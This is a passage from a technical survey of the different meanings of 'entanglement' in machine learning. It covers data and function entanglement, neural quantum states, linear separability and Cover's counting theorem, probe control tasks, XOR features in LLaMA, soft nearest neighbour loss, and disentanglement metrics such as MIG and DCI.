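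*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) examines which data suit networks whose layers combine only neighbouring positions. It encodes a labelled dataset as a single data tensor. Each example contributes the tensor product of its feature vectors, multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, and the data tensor is the average of these contributions. For the parity data above, with 1 encoded as (1, 0) and −1 as (0, 1), the data tensor is the grid of xy divided by four, which has no entanglement even though no line can separate the data.

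Their theorem concerns a tree-shaped network of width R, closely related to the arithmetic circuits. The relevant splits separate one contiguous block of features, such as a half, a quarter or an eighth of the sequence, from the rest. If the network can approximate the data tensor, the entropy across each of these splits is at most log R plus terms that shrink with the error. Conversely, if there are N features and the entropy across every split is at most ε²/(8N − 12) times log R, then some choice of weights brings the network within ε of the data tensor, with both scaled to length one.

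The paper calls low entanglement a necessary and sufficient condition, but the two thresholds are far apart. For 2,048 features, a width of 1,000 and an ε of 0.1, the sufficient condition requires an entropy below about six millionths of a bit. The necessary condition rules out only entropies above ten bits, and this threshold rises once the error terms are added. Most real data would fall in between, where the theorem is inconclusive. Alexander and colleagues note that the gap is unavoidable without knowing more about the data. It narrows considerably if the singular values after the R-th are known to be small. The theorem also covers only which solutions a network can express, not whether training will find them.

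The experiments used common networks that the theorem does not cover. The researchers swapped the positions of randomly chosen features in recordings of spoken words. More swaps meant higher entanglement across the block splits and lower accuracy for three kinds of network. They then tried to repair a fully shuffled dataset by reordering its features. Searching directly for the order with the least entanglement would take too long, so their algorithm places strongly correlated features near each other. The table gives test accuracies in percent and includes IGTD, an earlier reordering method designed for convolutional networks, for comparison.

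| Network | Original order | Shuffled | Reordered by correlation | Reordered by IGTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 59.8 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| S4 (recurrent) | 69.6 | 9.4 | 30.1 | 12.8 |
| Local self-attention | 48.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 7.0 |

Reordering recovered between an eighth and a third of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Alexander and colleagues suspect that shuffling also destroys structure their theory doesn't cover, such as the fact that a sound keeps its meaning when it occurs slightly later. The same reordering improved results on three tabular datasets. On one of them, the accuracy of a convolutional network rose from 82.5 to 91.2 percent, though XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 96 percent. These results are good evidence that the order of features matters to local networks, but weaker evidence that entanglement is the reason, because the algorithm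 reduced correlations, and the researchers checked only by experiment that these agree with entanglement. They did not test text, for which the best networks are usually not local.

### High rank from a narrow layer

*When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review by Chen, Gan and colleagues, has sections on quantum-inspired analysis of ordinary networks and on tensor methods for machine learning. The most direct follow-up to the research on these measures weakens the link between rank and network size.

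Wang, Paul and Fu (2026), in *Entangling power of neural networks*, consider a network that summarises x in K numbers and y in another K, then combines the two summaries with a decoder. If the decoder only adds up products of one number from each side, the function's rank is at most K. If the decoder is a polynomial of degree p in each summary, the maximum rank is the binomial coefficient "K + p choose p", which counts the different products of up to p of the K numbers. With ten numbers per side, the maximum is 11 for degree one and 184,756 for degree ten.

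A function can be maximally entangled even when the decoder receives only one number from each side. The smallest example is 1 + xy, where x and y are each 1 or −1. Each side passes on its own value, and the decoder multiplies the two and adds 1. The grid of outputs has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which after scaling is a Bell state. One number per side is also enough for longer inputs, but the decoder then needs a higher degree. Suppose each side holds 20 bits and the function is nonzero only when the two sides match. A decoder of degree one needs 1,048,575 numbers from each side, a decoder of degree 20 needs eight, and a decoder of degree 1,048,575 needs one.

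A high-degree decoder can still be a small network. If each side passes on its bits separately, a decoder that tests them pair by pair and multiplies the results needs units in proportion to the number of bits, and its depth grows only logarithmically. High function entanglement therefore does not require a wide layer or a large network. The 2017 limits apply to arithmetic circuits because those circuits combine the two halves of an image in a sum of products, with one product per channel.

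Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need their own proofs. Their central operation is self-attention, in which each position in a text receives a weighted sum of vectors from all positions. For their 2020 theorem, Levine and colleagues removed the ReLU functions, the softmax that normalises the attention weights, and another normalisation step. Each simplified layer multiplies three vectors. The separation rank can then grow double-exponentially with depth until the depth reaches roughly the logarithm of the width. Beyond that point, extra depth and extra width raise the rank to a similar degree.

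To justify the simplification, they cite a model by Press and colleagues that performs all its attention steps before any of its ReLU steps. It predicted text almost as well as the usual arrangement, with a perplexity of 18.82 against 18.63 (lower is better). ReLU layers act on each position separately, so attention must have done all the mixing between positions. This result makes the simplified network a reasonable model of the mixing, but doesn't extend the theorem to complete transformers.

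Levine and colleagues also trained transformers with 6 to 48 layers and found the predicted change in the value of depth. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, would have done better with 80 layers and a width of 13,500. The training runs support the predictions about shape more directly than they support separation rank as the explanation, because nobody measured separation rank in the trained models. The earlier advice about wide early or late layers does not apply to transformers, because every attention layer connects all positions and there is no tree of neighbouring patches to cut.

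### Networks that represent quantum states

In one application, the entanglement of a network's function is quantum entanglement. Since a 2017 paper by Carleo and Troyer, physicists have used neural networks as compact descriptions of quantum states. The inputs specify a joint state, with 1 or −1 for each qubit, and the output is that joint state's amplitude. The function's grid of values is therefore the quantum state's grid of amplitudes. The entanglement belongs to the quantum system that the network describes, not to the network.

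Researchers can directly control the entanglement of the state they model by choosing the network's connections. Harney, Paternostro and Pirandola (2021), in *Mixed State Entanglement Classification using Artificial Neural Networks*, use a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the amplitude by the hyperbolic cosine of a weighted sum of its inputs. For two qubits s₁ and s₂ and one hidden unit with equal weights w, the factor is cosh(ws₁ + ws₂). The grid of its values has rows (cosh 2w, 1) and (1, cosh 2w), so its rank is two unless w is zero. Removing the connection to s₂ leaves cosh(ws₁), which makes the two columns identical and the rank one, whatever the remaining weight.

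In a larger system, the same restriction assigns each hidden unit to one group of qubits, so the network can represent only states that factor between the groups. Harney and colleagues train such a network to copy a target state and treat a poor copy as a sign that the target is entangled between the groups. Unsuccessful training could also produce a poor copy, so the method is safer for estimating entanglement than for proving it. Harney and colleagues extended the method to mixed states by adding a layer that represents random mixing.

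The number of nonlinear operations in such a network limits how much entanglement it can represent. Paul (2025), in *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states*, proves that for a network with k nonlinear operations and n spins (two-state systems like qubits), the entropy across any split is at most proportional to k log n. Such a network depends on its inputs only through k + 1 weighted sums. If the operations are smooth enough, a polynomial in those sums approximates the output very closely. Multiplying out the polynomial gives a limited number of terms, each a function of the spins on one side of the split times a function of those on the other, which limits the rank and so the entropy.

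A single nonlinear operation can produce entanglement. It can select the joint states in which the spins add to zero, which for two spins gives the Bell state (01 + 10)/√2. For n spins, the entanglement entropy across an even split grows as half the logarithm of n. States whose entanglement entropy grows in proportion to subsystem size need at least about n/log n nonlinear operations. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not smooth at zero, but Paul reports numerical experiments that suggest the same growth.

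### Hidden layers

Function entanglement depends only on the function and the split, so it can't distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, one network can compute x + y by storing x in one hidden neuron and y in another, then adding them. Another can store x + y in one neuron and x − y in the other, then output the first, so each neuron responds to both inputs instead of just one. The function has one bit of entropy in both cases.

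A researcher can apply the measure to one neuron at a time in a hidden layer, treating the neuron's value as a function of the inputs. A neuron that stores x has rank one across the split between x and y, and a neuron that stores x + y has rank two. These ranks describe how each neuron depends on the inputs, but not how the neurons relate to each other or whether the layer stores its features along overlapping directions.

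## Linear separability: whether a flat boundary can divide labelled points

A finite set of points, each with one of two labels, is linearly separable if there is a list of weights w and a threshold t such that w · x is greater than t for every point x with the first label and less than t for every point x with the second. The boundary w · x = t is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

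Linear separability depends on both the points and their labels. The four corners of a square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), need labels before they can be called separable or inseparable. If the label is the first coordinate, the line x = 0.5 separates the two classes. So a claim that a layer's activations are linearly separable is incomplete unless it names the property used to label them.

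### Exclusive-or on the corners of a square

Exclusive-or labels the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) as 1, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) as 0. Each class occupies the two ends of a diagonal of a square, and the diagonals cross at the centre. If a line separated the classes, the centre would be on the same side as the 1s, because it lies halfway between them, and also on the same side as the 0s, for the same reason, which is impossible. In any number of dimensions, two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when the smallest convex shapes containing them share no points.

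Adding the product xy as a third coordinate makes the classes linearly separable. The corners become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The sum of the first two coordinates minus twice the third is 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the plane where this value equals 0.5 separates the classes. In the original square, this plane corresponds to a cross made of the lines x = 0.5 and y = 0.5.

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) treats curved boundaries as flat ones. A surface on which a weighted sum of fixed functions of the coordinates equals a constant, such as a sphere or another quadratic surface, is a hyperplane in the space whose coordinates are the values of those functions. A hidden layer of a neural network can compute such functions, so points that no flat boundary separates by label in one layer may be separable in the next.

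### Counting the separable labellings

There are 16 ways to label the corners of a square with 0s and 1s. Exclusive-or and its opposite are the only two that no line separates. Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For N points in n dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

L(N, n) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The points must be in general position, which means that no n or fewer of them are linearly dependent.

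Most classifiers also have a threshold, or bias, so their boundaries don't have to pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every point turns the threshold into one more weight, which raises n by one. The corners of the square then have n = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. For the square, the three corners other than (1, 1) have eight labellings, all separable. For six of these, some separating line passes through (1, 1). Shifting the line slightly can put (1, 1) on either side, so each of the six extends to two separable labellings. In the other two, (0, 0) has one label and its neighbours have the other. (1, 1) must have the same label as the neighbours, so each extends to only one separable labelling. The total is 12 + 2 = 14.

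In general, requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so L(N, n−1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives L(N+1, n) = L(N, n) + L(N, n−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula. Cover's 1964 report lists several authors who had already proved the result, all with variants of a proof by the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

When N is at most n, the sum includes every term and every labelling is separable. When N = 2n, the sum includes exactly half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. The change from nearly all to nearly none becomes sharper as the dimension grows. For a layer of 4,096 activations and a probe with a bias, n is 4,097:

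| Number of points in general position | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,097 | All |
| 7,784 | All but about two in a million |
| 8,194 | Half |
| 8,604 | About five in a million |

Cover proposed 2n random patterns as the natural capacity of a linear classifier with n adjustable weights. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) analyses a method that repeatedly divides a set of classes into two groups at random and keeps the divisions that a flat boundary can make. The same threshold limits this method, which is infeasible if the dimension is clearly below half the number of classes, because finding even one usable division would take exponentially many attempts.

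Real activations may not be in general position. A flat boundary can usually produce all 16 labellings of four points in three-dimensional space, but only eight if the points lie on a straight line. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, object that Cover's assumption ignores the structure of the data, and derive counts for data that occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space. An estimate based on a layer's width can therefore be higher than the number of labellings a probe could fit.

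### High accuracy from dimension alone

Suppose a researcher takes 4,000 texts, labels each one by coin flip, and trains a linear probe on a layer of 4,096 activations. If the activation vectors are in general position, some linear probe can label all 4,000 texts correctly, even though the labels have nothing to do with the texts. So perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence about the network when there are few examples relative to the layer's width.

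Perfect training accuracy is also common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six text datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. A perceptron made none in 144. Some of the other cases may also be separable, because the perceptron stopped after 2,000 passes through the data and the first classifier's solver sometimes gave convergence warnings.

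A perfect fit also leaves much of the boundary undetermined. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two separating boundaries can put it in different classes. With random labels in a high-dimensional space, almost every new point is ambiguous until there are about two training points per dimension. With ten per dimension, about one in nine is still ambiguous. His calculation leaves out that real classes tend to form clusters and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between them, both of which help in practice.

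Accuracy on new examples is a better guide, because a probe trained on labels chosen by coin flip will get only about half of them right. But high accuracy still doesn't show that the network has computed the property. The activations may just preserve which words were in the input, and the probe may learn to infer the property from them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy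 on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes perform about equally well on the real task. On the control task, the probe with 1,000 hidden units memorises almost everything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe memorises less, but still a lot.

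Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher only because word identity is easier to read from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which reads properties by prompting the language model, raised an objection to this reasoning. Its method scored 74.48 percent on random word tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control tasks rest on the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task, so any success must come from the probe. But the tags depend only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word contains everything needed to look them up. Low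 selectivity may therefore reflect the word information preserved in the representation as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The control probes therefore learn from labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

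When the labels mark two separately collected sets of texts, random labels are not a sufficient control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that a model saw in training, also requires a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets. The paper warns that if a linear probe can't find a property, the layer may still contain it in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

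### Random and untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network with one whose weights are random. This network has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different vectors, which a probe may be able to use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar check on BERT, a 2018 language model. The researchers used linear probes on each layer to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing but not significantly better than the random copies, though the later layers showed an upward trend.

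For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already available from the vectors for individual words. The comparison measures what training adds to the information in those vectors.

Training adds much more in some other tests. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) followed one model through training and probed it for 164 contrasts. Median probe accuracy on the residual stream, the running total of vectors to which each layer adds its output, rose from 0.653 before training to 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint. For the 31 contrasts probed on hidden units, the median before training was 0.802. Accuracy with shuffled labels was 0.50, so the untrained network's scores were above chance.

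The 0.802 shows why 50 percent is often the wrong baseline. If a researcher reports 85 percent accuracy on such a contrast, most of the gain over guessing could come from the architecture and the inputs. Most of the scores after training are too close to 1 to show which properties are represented better, or which layers or stages of training represent them better.

Random networks also score above chance without a trained probe. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) detects features from a few raw dimensions of the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for three language models with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between word vectors that random projection preserves.

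These results all show that random networks preserve information about their inputs, but the gap in probe accuracy between random and trained networks ranges from undetectable to very large. Accuracy on the trained network doesn't predict the gap, so researchers have to measure the random-network baseline for each task. Even a probe that beats this baseline shows only that the property is readable, a claim that Shi and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature.

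### Exclusive-ors of unrelated features

If a language model stores a property a along one direction and an unrelated property b along another, and adds them, the activations for the four combinations form a parallelogram. No linear probe can then classify all four correctly for "a or b but not both". If the combinations are equally common, a linear probe's accuracy is at most 75 percent, which it can reach by testing for "a or b".

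Samuel Marks expected probes on a real language model to fail in this way, but they succeeded. In his 2024 LessWrong post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, he used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B. The probes detected whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They also detected the exclusive-or of these two properties with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it.

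The training set had about 2,400 statements with 5,120 activations each, so by Cover's count a probe could have fitted almost any labels. The result is surprising because accuracy was measured on statements held out from training.

If the result held for all features, a model with ten readable features would also have 1,013 readable exclusive-or combinations of two or more of them, and researchers using probes would need some way to tell the basic features from the combinations. A probe trained to find a on data in which b never varies could also learn the exclusive-or of a and b instead, and would then fail when b changed.

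Marks and the people who replied proposed several explanations. The simplest is that a high-dimensional network applies so many nonlinear operations that some direction will match the exclusive-or by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, but their accuracy on the exclusive-or did not exceed the 75 percent baseline. A commenter who passed artificial features through random layers found that the exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Random computation can produce the effect under some conditions, but it does not seem to explain the result in LLaMA.

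Another commenter suggested that the model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is also present, for instance because both depend on some of the same attention heads. Even a small difference would let a linear probe recover the exclusive-or. Suppose the four combinations produce the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1), where the 0.1 is a side effect of having both features. The first coordinate plus the second minus 20 times the third is then 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is exactly the exclusive-or. This probe is fragile, though, because it also multiplies any noise in the third coordinate by 20.

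Others thought the combinations might be useful to the model. Early layers have no information about which ones later layers will need, so training may favour computing many of them in advance. Combining a property with "not" could also help the model handle negation. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that the probe adds up weak signals from many features, each slightly correlated with the exclusive-or.

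The interference and usefulness explanations both predict that basic features vary more strongly in the activations than their combinations. Marks's data fit this prediction. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third directions of greatest variation, and their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth. A probe trained on limited data would then rely mostly on the basic feature, which may be why probes often work on new data despite the problem described above.

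Later tests in the discussion limited the claim. One reader tried a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two properties. Probes read each property with over 90 percent accuracy but reached only 75 percent on the exclusive-or, no better than the baseline. The reader had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, others found accuracy above 75 percent only in the last layer at one stage of training.

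A reader also noticed that some accuracies for the shuffled network were well below 50 percent, which should not happen with independent training and test data. Marks had split a small, balanced dataset in two. If statements about India happened to be true more often than false in the training part, they had to be false more often in the test part, so a probe that learned this accidental pattern would do worse than guessing. He reran the experiments on 10,000 inputs as a check, but noted that the properties still depended on single words. The experiments show that probes can read some seemingly useless exclusive-ors from LLaMA-2-13B, but not whether this holds for arbitrary features or in other models, or what causes it.

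### Class tangling and the soft nearest neighbour loss

Machine-learning researchers also describe labelled points as "entangled" when the classes lie close together, a looser property than linear inseparability. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) define a precise measure of this kind of entanglement in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*.

Choose a point i from a batch of b points, then choose one of the others as its neighbour at random, with closer points more likely. The loss is low if the neighbour usually has the same label:

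loss = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ (j ≠ i, same label as i) exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) ÷ Σ (k ≠ i) exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

The fraction is the probability of choosing a neighbour with the same label, and the temperature T sets how quickly that probability falls with distance. For the corners of a square with exclusive-or labels and T = 1, each corner's only same-class neighbour is diagonally opposite, so the fraction is 0.16 and the loss is 1.86. If the label is the first coordinate, one of the two nearest corners is in the same class, and the loss is 0.86. Frosst and colleagues avoid choosing T by hand by using the temperature that gives the lowest loss.

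In this example the inseparable labels are also the more tangled ones, but either property can occur without the other. Suppose each corner of the square holds a tight cluster of points, and the clusters have exclusive-or labels. Almost all of a point's nearest neighbours then share its label, so the loss is near zero, but no line separates the classes. Frosst and colleagues note that a low loss allows a class to consist of several widely separated clusters.

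The opposite case has three points of one class at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and three of the other directly above them at (0, 1), (10, 1) and (20, 1). The line y = 0.5 separates the classes, but every point's nearest neighbour is in the other class, and the chance of choosing a neighbour from the point's own class stays below one half at every temperature. Dividing the horizontal coordinates by 100 turns the rows into two compact clusters with a low loss. This does not affect separability, because the change is linear and reversible.

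A good classifier need not untangle the classes steadily from layer to layer. Frosst and colleagues measured how tangled the classes were in each layer of the last block of a ResNet, an image-recognition network, as it learned to classify small photographs. Tangling fell at first in every layer, then rose again in all but the last, where a linear classifier has to separate the classes. The researchers suggest that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share.

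They then trained networks to classify correctly while also rewarding them for tangling the classes in their hidden layers. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82 to 99.16 percent on handwritten digits (MNIST), from 90.25 to 91.06 on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and from 89.71 to 89.90 on the photographs (CIFAR10). The paper also reports a gain on house numbers (SVHN), but the averages it gives are higher than the best runs and match the CIFAR10 averages, so they are probably a copying error.

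The gains are small, and Frosst and colleagues deliberately left out the other methods that normally reduce overfitting. An automatic search over 64 training runs could either reward or penalise tangling, and it settled on rewarding it. This supports their explanation that tangling discourages overfitting, but doesn't show how much rewarding it would help a network that already uses those other methods. The result does show that a hidden layer can have tangled classes and still help the final layer separate them, so "entangled" need not describe a defect.

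### Untangling object manifolds

Neuroscientists use "untangling" for something closer to linear separability. As an object moves, turns or changes size, the responses of a population of neurons trace out a set of points called the object's manifold. James DiCarlo and David Cox argued in 2007 that the manifolds of different objects are tangled together in the eye and early visual areas, and that later areas reshape them until a hyperplane can separate one object from the others.

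The four tight clusters with exclusive-or labels above are untangled according to the soft nearest neighbour loss but tangled in DiCarlo and Cox's sense, and the opposite is true of the two long rows. A paper that reports "untangling" therefore has to specify whether it measured distances between neighbours or looked for a flat boundary.

SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky later extended Cover's capacity from points to manifolds. They give every point on a manifold the same label and define capacity as the largest number of manifolds per dimension for which a hyperplane can still separate almost all random labellings. When each manifold is a single point, the capacity is two, as in Cover's result. It is lower for manifolds that extend in many directions, because the hyperplane must keep all of a manifold's points on the same side. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from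 Equivariant Representations* (2021) generalises Cover's theorem to objects whose views are related by a known group of transformations, such as translations or rotations.

Researchers have since applied manifold capacity to language models. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses problems whose intermediate results form a tree. It divides a model's activation vectors into two classes by the correct value at one node, then finds the smallest number of dimensions, N*, in which the classes are still linearly separable after a random projection. The capacity is 2/N*, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.01 if the classes need 200 dimensions instead of 20.

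A probe with access to thousands of dimensions might score 100 percent in both cases, but capacity can still distinguish layers. Measuring capacity also requires no training, which removes the risk of mistaking what the probe learned for what the network learned. But capacity still depends on the labels, so the same activation vectors can have a high capacity for one node of the tree and a low capacity for another.

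## Disentanglement: one factor of variation for each part of a code

A photograph of an object depends on the object's shape and material, the lighting and the camera's position. Causes like these, which can change one at a time, are called factors of variation. Each affects many pixels, and most pixels depend on several factors. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses "entangled" to describe this overlap in raw data, and gives the example of a face whose identity and expression affect the same pixels.

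Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, wanted networks to use large amounts of unlabelled data to learn a code that separates the factors. A code is the list of numbers that a network produces for an input. They distinguished this from invariance. A face recogniser can become invariant to expression by discarding all information about it, whereas a disentangled code keeps the expression but stores it separately from the identity. They preferred disentanglement because designers often don't know which factors later tasks will need. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a simple transformation, such as a linear one, should be enough to use the factors, ideally by reading only a few of the code's numbers.

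Neither paper defines a test. Bengio and colleagues left open how to turn the aim into something a network could be trained to do.

### A definition based on transformations

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) start from the ways the world can change. Their example is an object on a grid that can move or change hue. An object that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and the hues form a circle, so every change can be undone.

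The first step in applying the definition is to sort the changes into groups. A group is a set of changes that can be combined and reversed, such as all the moves along one row. The groups must be independent, so moving the object and then recolouring it must give the same result as recolouring it and then moving it.

Next, every transformation of the object needs a matching operation on the code. If w is the state of the world, f(w) is its code and g is a transformation, the condition is f(g·w) = g·f(w). Encoding the transformed object must give the same numbers as encoding the original object and then applying the matching operation.

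Finally, the code has to divide into parts, each changed by only one group. A part can have several dimensions. It doesn't have to line up with the individual numbers in the code, because any set of directions can serve as its axes.

Requiring the groups to be independent rules out some factors that seem natural. If you turn a book 90 degrees about a vertical axis and then 90 degrees about a horizontal one, it ends up in a different orientation than if you reverse the order. Rotations about three axes are therefore not independent groups, and no code can disentangle them. A code can still keep all rotations in one part and colour in another.

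When the code is a vector space, its parts join by direct sum. Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which each transformation must multiply its part of the code by a matrix. The pieces of code this version excludes are exactly those on which two groups both act through a tensor product.

### Two codes for colour and position

Suppose an object has four possible positions in a ring, x = 0 to 3, and four possible hues in a ring, c = 0 to 3. We can write each number as a point on a circle: 0 is (1, 0), 1 is (0, 1), 2 is (−1, 0) and 3 is (0, −1). Code A consists of the point for x followed by the point for c. Code B consists of the point for x + c, starting again from 0 after 3, followed by the point for c.

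| Position | Hue | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 0, 1) |

In code A, a move rotates the first pair by a quarter turn, and a change of hue rotates the second pair by a quarter turn. Quarter turns are linear, so code A passes even the stricter test. Code A is a smaller version of an example that Higgins and colleagues work out.

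Code B contains the same information, because one can read the hue from the second pair and subtract it from the first. But a change of hue alters both pairs. Choosing the parts differently doesn't help. Changing the hue by two steps reverses the sign of all four numbers, and so of any weighted sum of them. A weighted sum that ignores hue would have to equal its own negative, which makes it zero for every object. No part of code B can therefore hold the position alone. (Treated as complex numbers, its first pair is the point for x multiplied by the point for c, which is the kind of tensor product that the linear definition excludes.)

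Code B passes if we choose different factors. The first group still consists of moves, but the second now consists of steps that change the hue by one and move the object back by one. These steps leave x + c unchanged, so they affect only the second pair. The two groups are independent and together produce every state.

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a world's transformations can often be divided in several ways, including undesirable ones that mix colour with position. They call the division into position and colour "natural" and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world, but leave that to later research. Their definition can test a code only after someone has chosen the factors.

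They also trained a network on images of their grid world. It learned roughly one number for each factor, and a move shifted the corresponding number by a constant amount. They judged this an acceptable approximation to a disentangled code, though the network did not represent positions and hues as rings.

### Two scores and where they disagree

Real codes never pass such a test exactly, so researchers use scores. When Eastwood and Williams proposed theirs in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), they reported that visual inspection was still the standard method. Both scores below require the true value of every factor for each example.

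Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG. The mutual information I between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each of the K factors, one finds the two coordinates of the code that have the most mutual information with it, and takes the difference:

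MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(best coordinate; factor k) − I(second-best coordinate; factor k) ] ÷ H(factor k)

H is the factor's entropy, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second-best coordinate penalises codes that spread a factor over rotated axes or store it twice.

Eastwood and Williams score a code on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train a predictor for each factor and record how important each coordinate is to its predictions. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate is important for only one factor. To compute it, they convert each coordinate's importances into shares, subtract the entropy of those shares (with logarithms to base K, the number of factors) from one, and average the results over coordinates, giving important coordinates more weight. They compute completeness similarly, using each factor's importances across the coordinates. Informativeness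 is based on the predictors' errors.

The next table gives these scores for four codes of x and c, which are now ordinary numbers from 0 to 3 that vary independently. The scores assume that the predictors make no errors and rely equally on equally useful coordinates. The last column applies the general definition by Higgins and colleagues.

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | Separate parts for x and c? |
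|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (x, x, c, c) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| (4x + c, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| (x + c, x − c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, along diagonal directions |

MIG and DCI disentanglement give opposite results for the second and third codes. Storing each factor twice leaves no gap between the two coordinates most informative about it, so the MIG is zero even though no coordinate mixes factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives a similar example in which the code for a rectangle contains its length, the square of its length, its width and the cube of its width.

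The third code packs both factors into one number, and a nonlinear predictor can recover each of them from it. Its MIG is perfect because the other coordinate contains nothing, so in effect the MIG measures completeness. *FAVAE* (2019) warns of this problem and excludes such cases from its experiments.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues examined five scores and concluded that only the MIG is reliably high for codes with the property it was designed to measure and low for codes without it. DCI disentanglement can be too low. In their example, each of eleven coordinates has 80 percent of its importance for a different factor and 2 percent for each of the other ten. The score is only 0.6, because it is based on entropy, which rises sharply when even a small share of importance is spread over many factors. The FactorVAE score can be too high. It is computed by holding one factor fixed and finding which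 coordinate varies least, so a code whose three coordinates were all nearly even mixtures of three factors received a perfect 1.

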